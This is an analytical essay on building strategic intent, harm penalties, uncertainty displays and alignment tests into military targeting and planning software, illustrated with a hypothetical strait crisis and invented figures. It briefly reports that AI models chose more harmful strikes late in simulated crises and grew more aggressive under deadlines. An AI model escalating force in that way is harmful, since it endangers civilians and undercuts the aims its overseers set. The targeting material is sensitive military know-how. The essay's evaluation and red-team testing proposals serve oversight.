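Officers can review only so many targets a day, so some researchers want to build part of the review into the software. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets in a day, and a program could take strategic harm into account for all of them if someone first stated the government's aims in a form the program could use. Much of this work has only been proposed or, in one case, tried only in a board game.

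### Intent as goals and constraints

An officer can convey intent in a few sentences, but a planning program needs it in a form it can calculate with, such as goals, which specify how much the commander wants something, and constraints, which rule out some choices. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to extract both from ordinary writing. They used Risk, a board game in which players fight over territory.

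The researchers recruited 230 people online. Each player saw a map of 21 territories where two opponents had already placed their troops, and then placed 14 troops. The player rated six fixed goals from −100 to 100. For the goal "maximize battles", 100 meant fighting as often as possible and −100 as rarely as possible. The player also chose up to eight constraints from a list of 190, such as keeping troops on a particular continent, and described the strategy in a paragraph of about 100 words. Most players did this several times, which produced 1,053 examples.

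The model received the paragraph and the troop positions and had to infer the player's goals and constraints. It did significantly better than the average human interpreter and better than ChatGPT. The version of ChatGPT tested dates from 2023 at the latest, so newer models may close that gap. The human results suggest that a short statement of intent leaves much unclear even to human readers, at least when they do not know the writer.

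In the strait, such a program might turn the cabinet's wishes into scores of 60 for destroying launchers and 90 for keeping contact with the coastal state's navy, and a ban on strikes within a kilometre of the naval headquarters. The air commander would then have the priorities that his order left out. Denzel complained that machine-written plans obscure such choices, and scores would make them easier to see. A cabinet may refuse to supply scores for that reason, since a divided coalition can agree on vague wording more easily than on exact numbers.

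Some of what intent conveys is hard to encode. The game had six goals that never changed, whereas a government may discover new goals during a war. A list of constraints also leaves out the reasons for them. If the constraints do not mention tankers, a program may recommend a strike on a launcher parked beside one, but a pilot who knew the reasons for the constraints would question that strike.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) judge that machines could meet several of the principles of mission command in some contexts but not in others. They think a machine can hold a working model of a commander's intent without understanding it as a person would. They illustrate this with a fictional operation but do not test it.

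Translating intent into numbers could also weaken a staff's shared understanding of its aims. Armies repeat their orders, discuss them in groups and restate them in several forms. US Army researchers McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues argue in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) that these habits give staffs the shared understanding they need under stress, and that new technology often replaces these habits. A staff that entered scores without discussing them might produce a precise statement of aims that few of its officers could explain.

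### Limits and penalties

Once someone has put numbers on strategic harm, software can subtract it from military value:

score = military value − *w* × strategic harm

The weight *w* sets how much the harm counts. The software removes any option on a list of forbidden actions, then picks the remaining option with the highest score. If *w* is zero, it ranks options by military value alone, as in the earlier example of four strikes. The figures below are invented.

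| Option | Military value | Strategic harm | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 3 | Score if *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike launchers in the port | 10 | 4 | 8 | −2 | −22 |
| Strike launchers inland | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 4 | −1 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike the naval headquarters (forbidden) | 40 | 10 | 35 | 10 | −40 |

Given the same intelligence, the software chooses among the three permitted options according to the weight *w*. It recommends striking the port when *w* is below 1, striking the inland launchers when *w* is between 1 and 7, and holding fire when *w* is above 7. Someone with the authority to speak for the cabinet has to choose the weight, because it expresses how much the talks matter compared with the launchers.

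The naval headquarters shows why a force might want bans as well as penalties. Its military value is so high that it would outscore every other option at a weight of either 0.5 or 3, but the ban removes it regardless of its score. However, a ban covers only what somebody anticipated. If the forbidden zone has a radius of one kilometre, the software may still recommend a target 1,001 metres away.

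Penalties can fail less visibly, because halving every estimate of strategic harm changes the ranking in the same way as halving *w*. An office under pressure to produce targets could therefore undo the cabinet's choice of weight without changing *w* itself. An Israeli unit reportedly did something similar with Lavender's threshold.

A penalty on each strike also misses harm that accumulates, as in the earlier example of 80 strikes that cut off the coast. If each strike has a harm of 0.5, software could keep a running total and pause for a decision when the total reached 20, after the fortieth strike. This assumes that the harms simply add up, which they may not.

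Limits and penalties are routine mathematics, but using them to account for strategic harm is mostly a proposal. McDowell and colleagues imagine staff officers who tell a planning program to stay between 800 and 1,000 metres above mountains, or who penalise plans that endanger soldiers and equipment. They also want the software to analyse political implications, but do not explain how it would score them. Such weights can have unintended effects. In Corbett's simulation of a squad, a tiny reward for approaching the enemy ended up outweighing the reward for fighting.

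### Uncertainty, old data and rejected options

A reviewer who sees only a ranked list cannot tell which entries rest on weak evidence. The display could also show the software's confidence level, the date someone last checked the data, and the options the software rejected. For the school at Minab, an entry reading "naval building, last checked nine years ago" might have prompted someone to check a newer image, although commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had.

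A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the software is right. Of 100 vehicles that the software labels as launchers with 90% confidence, about 90 should turn out to be launchers. In *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn that image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. Testers can find this fault by checking a sample of the labels against other evidence.

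Testers cannot check a plan the way they check whether software has identified a vehicle correctly. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph published by the US Army War College in August, borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle, such as the type of a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, may stay unsolved however much data the staff collects. If software gives a plan a 70% chance of reopening a strait, the plan can be tried only once in the war, and a single outcome cannot show whether 70% was right.

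Some figures may be guesses rather than calculations. Pfaff reports that Donovan, the system in the War College exercises, could not compute terrain and movement rates, so any answer it gave about them would be a guess. A display should therefore mark which numbers the software measured or calculated and which a language model produced as text.

Pfaff wants displays to show uncertainty so that staffs keep looking for other explanations. In his opening scenario, software flags armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers suspect either a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, and they have the software look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one or the other. If the screen had shown only the most likely explanation, they might not have searched further.

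Rejected options are at least as important for strategy. McDowell and colleagues tell a story about a future Army major whose software offers three plans, ranked by their chance of success, while his unit is under attack. The first two have much higher chances, so he examines only those, and the reader never learns what the third was. He may have been right to ignore it. The story is meant to promote the technology, but it also shows how completely a ranking can direct a hurried officer's attention. A display could guard against this by always including the option to hold fire, along with the plan that would rank first if strategic harm were given more weight.

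Confidence scores are already in use, while Pfaff's standards for displays are proposals. All such displays take time to read, and a reviewer with 72 seconds per target will not read three extra columns. Pfaff also cites the argument that automation is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. If nearly all warnings about old data turn out to be unimportant, officers will soon learn to click past them all, including any that matter.

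### Recommendations that expire

Software could withdraw a recommendation when the information or aims it was based on change, instead of displaying a warning. For each target, it would store the date of the images, the estimate of civilian harm and the version of the government's aims used in the ranking. If the cabinet opened talks, for example, it would issue a new version of its aims. Every target ranked under the old version would then lose its approval until the software ranked it again and an officer approved it.

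The time limit for data should depend on how quickly the type of target changes. The launchers in the earlier example, which stay in one place for 20 minutes on average, have an 80% chance of still being there after about four and a half minutes. If buildings change use once every 20 years on average, 36% of them would have a new use after nine years. To keep that figure below 1%, someone would have to check each building about every ten weeks.

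Such a rule requires shared records, because software cannot withdraw a target from a spreadsheet it cannot access. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe American air planners who work in spreadsheets and slides, often in separate copies because security rules and poor communications prevent them from editing one master file. If new information moves a target to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to it. The two researchers propose a single system that gives every headquarters the latest data. Software could withdraw a target from that system.

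The designers would also have to decide what happens when an update fails to arrive. If approvals lapse without a regular signal, an enemy can stop the strikes by jamming communications, but if approvals continue, a unit that has lost contact may keep pursuing an outdated aim.

Secrecy is a more awkward problem. A cabinet that has opened secret talks with the coastal state's navy will not want to reveal them to everyone who uses the targeting system. Maven, for example, had 20,000 active users in 2025. The system could withdraw the targets without giving a reason, but an attentive user might still notice that they were all close to naval officers. To protect the talks, a cabinet might therefore leave the old aim in the system and risk a strike that ends them. The rule is a sketch of what software could do, and a test would have to measure how often people renewed expired targets without looking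 at them.

### Resupply and the 72-hour air plan

The CSET study is mainly about two jobs related to choosing targets, one of which is keeping American artillery supplied with ammunition. Staffs forecast how much each unit will fire, collect reports of what it has left, place orders and plan deliveries. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think an extension of Maven could combine this information and draft a delivery plan in minutes, much as parcel companies do every day.

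The other job is planning each day's air missions, which takes 72 hours. Planners match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, tankers and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the missions begin. The armed forces settled on this timetable during the Vietnam War, and one of the two researchers saw it repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Scheduling the aircraft now takes 12 to 18 hours, and the researchers estimate that software could cut this to a few hours, including human review.

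A shorter planning cycle could bring air strikes closer to the government's aims. If the cabinet changes its guidance at noon on Monday, the first full plan based on the new guidance begins at noon on Thursday. Commanders can cancel or swap some missions before then, but rearranging dozens affects every tanker and escort. Software that reworked the schedule in minutes would make it easier to drop strikes that no longer fit the guidance. It could also help a commander add targets that nobody had examined for long, and one of the risks the study lists is pressure to cut the time and people for difficult judgements.

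Neither system exists yet, although the armed forces have some of the parts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect building the software to be easier than obtaining the data. A scheduling program may find two available pilots and two aircraft that can carry the right missile, but only the pilots' squadron knows whether they are qualified to fire it. The data such a program needs are scattered across the files of hundreds of small units, although Goldfarb and Lindsay counted logistics as a task with plentiful data.

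The study leaves out the first stage of air planning, in which staffs turn strategic guidance into objectives, and the last, in which they assess the results. It therefore makes a good case that software can speed up the middle stages, where the aim is already fixed, but it offers no evidence about whether the plan would serve that aim better.

### Testing a whole campaign

The Air Force's DASH experiments scored each plan separately, so a program could do well in them even if its plans, over a month of fighting, failed to serve the strategic aim. A longer test would simulate a campaign from the first strike to the end, with an opponent who adapts, and would score it by the political result. Such a test could compare, for example, a program that only ranks launchers with one that also receives the daily count of merchant ships and gives launchers a lower priority if the count does not rise.

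| Simulated opponent | Days the strait is open, Program 1 | Days the strait is open, Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops attacking when it loses its launchers | 22 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Switches to mines | 3 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Offers talks on day ten | 5 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Testers who simulated only the first opponent would choose Program 1. If the other two opponents are equally likely, Program 1 is the better choice only when the first is more than about 70% likely. No simulation can establish that likelihood, because it depends on how the real coastal state would behave.

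The main risk in a campaign test comes from the simulated opponent, because its program will contain the programmer's beliefs about the war. According to Schmitt, American leaders assumed in 2026 that Iran would leave the Strait of Hormuz open. In a simulator built on that assumption, a campaign that led to the strait's closure would have scored well. Testers can reduce the risk by having people with different views write the opponents, and by including at least one opponent that does not behave as the strategy requires.

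The tests also need to run to the end of each simulated crisis, because the models Drinkall tested chose more harmful strikes late in a crisis. They need to include deadlines as well, because GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in Payne's games when there was a deadline.

### Alignment as a condition of readiness

The Pentagon rates new technology on a scale of readiness from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has proved itself in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, object that this scale was designed mainly for hardware. A program can pass a demonstration in the field and still fail when it meets data unlike those it was trained on. They propose five further conditions that an AI system must meet before a force uses it:

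- alignment with the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that commanders set
- confidence based on evidence from tests
- oversight throughout the system's life
- suitable data
- trained users

Browne and Bailey call alignment arguably the most important part of their framework, because an AI system can produce results that are "tactically effective but strategically or ethically unacceptable". To test alignment, evaluators would run the system through many scenarios, including some designed to provoke it into recommending a forbidden action, and fail it if it ever did. Browne and Bailey concede that nobody can prove a system fully aligned, that someone must decide how much alignment is enough, and that tight limits may make a system less effective. The framework is still a proposal, but they think evaluators could apply much of it with existing tools.

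A system that commits no violations in 300 test scenarios could still have a true violation rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At 300 recommendations a day, that rate would mean an average of three violations daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a violation, and either limit would hold only if the scenarios resembled the war in which the system was used.

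The test also covers a system's prohibitions better than its goals. A program that always recommended holding fire would pass, and so would one that destroyed launchers within every limit while the ships stayed in port. The definition refers to the goals of commanders, and the air commander in the strait ordered the destruction of launchers, so he could truthfully certify the second program as aligned. For the condition to protect the strategic aim, the evaluators would have to take the goals from the cabinet and include scenarios in which the commander's order conflicts with the cabinet's aim.

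Pfaff would judge readiness by how well the whole arrangement of people, data and software fits its surroundings: whether it represents those surroundings clearly, produces plausible explanations, and makes better decisions with experience. He argues that a good record offers little assurance in a new situation, and that accurate output can still be useless. He recommends designing for fit, building in continuous feedback, marking the points where a person must decide, and developing measures for all of this.

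One measure Pfaff favours is "cognitive resonance", the degree to which a system's recommendations match the preferences and expectations of the person who decides. Resonance could help a commander understand and use the advice. But if a commander expects more strikes to reopen the strait, a system that recommends more strikes would score highly. Pfaff warns that trust based on experience can reinforce people's biases, and a high resonance score might be a sign of such reinforcement.

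### Measuring effects and learning from them

Unless someone assesses what a tool's recommendations achieved, its developers can improve it only by the standards it already meets. American targeting doctrine requires an assessment after each strike. As Pfaff describes it, staffs evaluate the physical damage, the effect on the target's function and the effect on the wider system. In the strait, they would check whether the launcher is wrecked, whether its battery can still fire and whether the missile force still works. They would have to measure separately whether merchant ships are sailing.

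Pfaff proposes that staffs rescore the human and machine system in every cycle and follow the trend. He also proposes that they reconsider whether other goals matter and whether reaching the present one would have unwanted consequences. He illustrates the danger of neglecting this with the Natufians, a prehistoric people who learned that a herd of gazelles needs only a few males and so hunted the males, picking the largest. Each hunt succeeded by the hunters' own measure, but the remaining small males fathered small offspring, and in time the herd no longer provided enough meat.

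Feedback about strategy is hard to interpret. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern in the data. A staff therefore needs many comparable results, which a single war rarely provides.

Suppose the average number of ships passing each day varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 10, for reasons such as weather and freight rates. The headquarters wants to know whether a new target list changes traffic by five ships a day. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change), it would need about 63 weeks with the new list and 63 with the old one. To detect a change of 20 ships a day, it would need only about four weeks of each. With regular feedback, the headquarters could therefore learn within two months that a list was driving most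 of the ships away. Finding out which of two similar lists did slightly less harm could take more than two years, and the war would probably be over by then.
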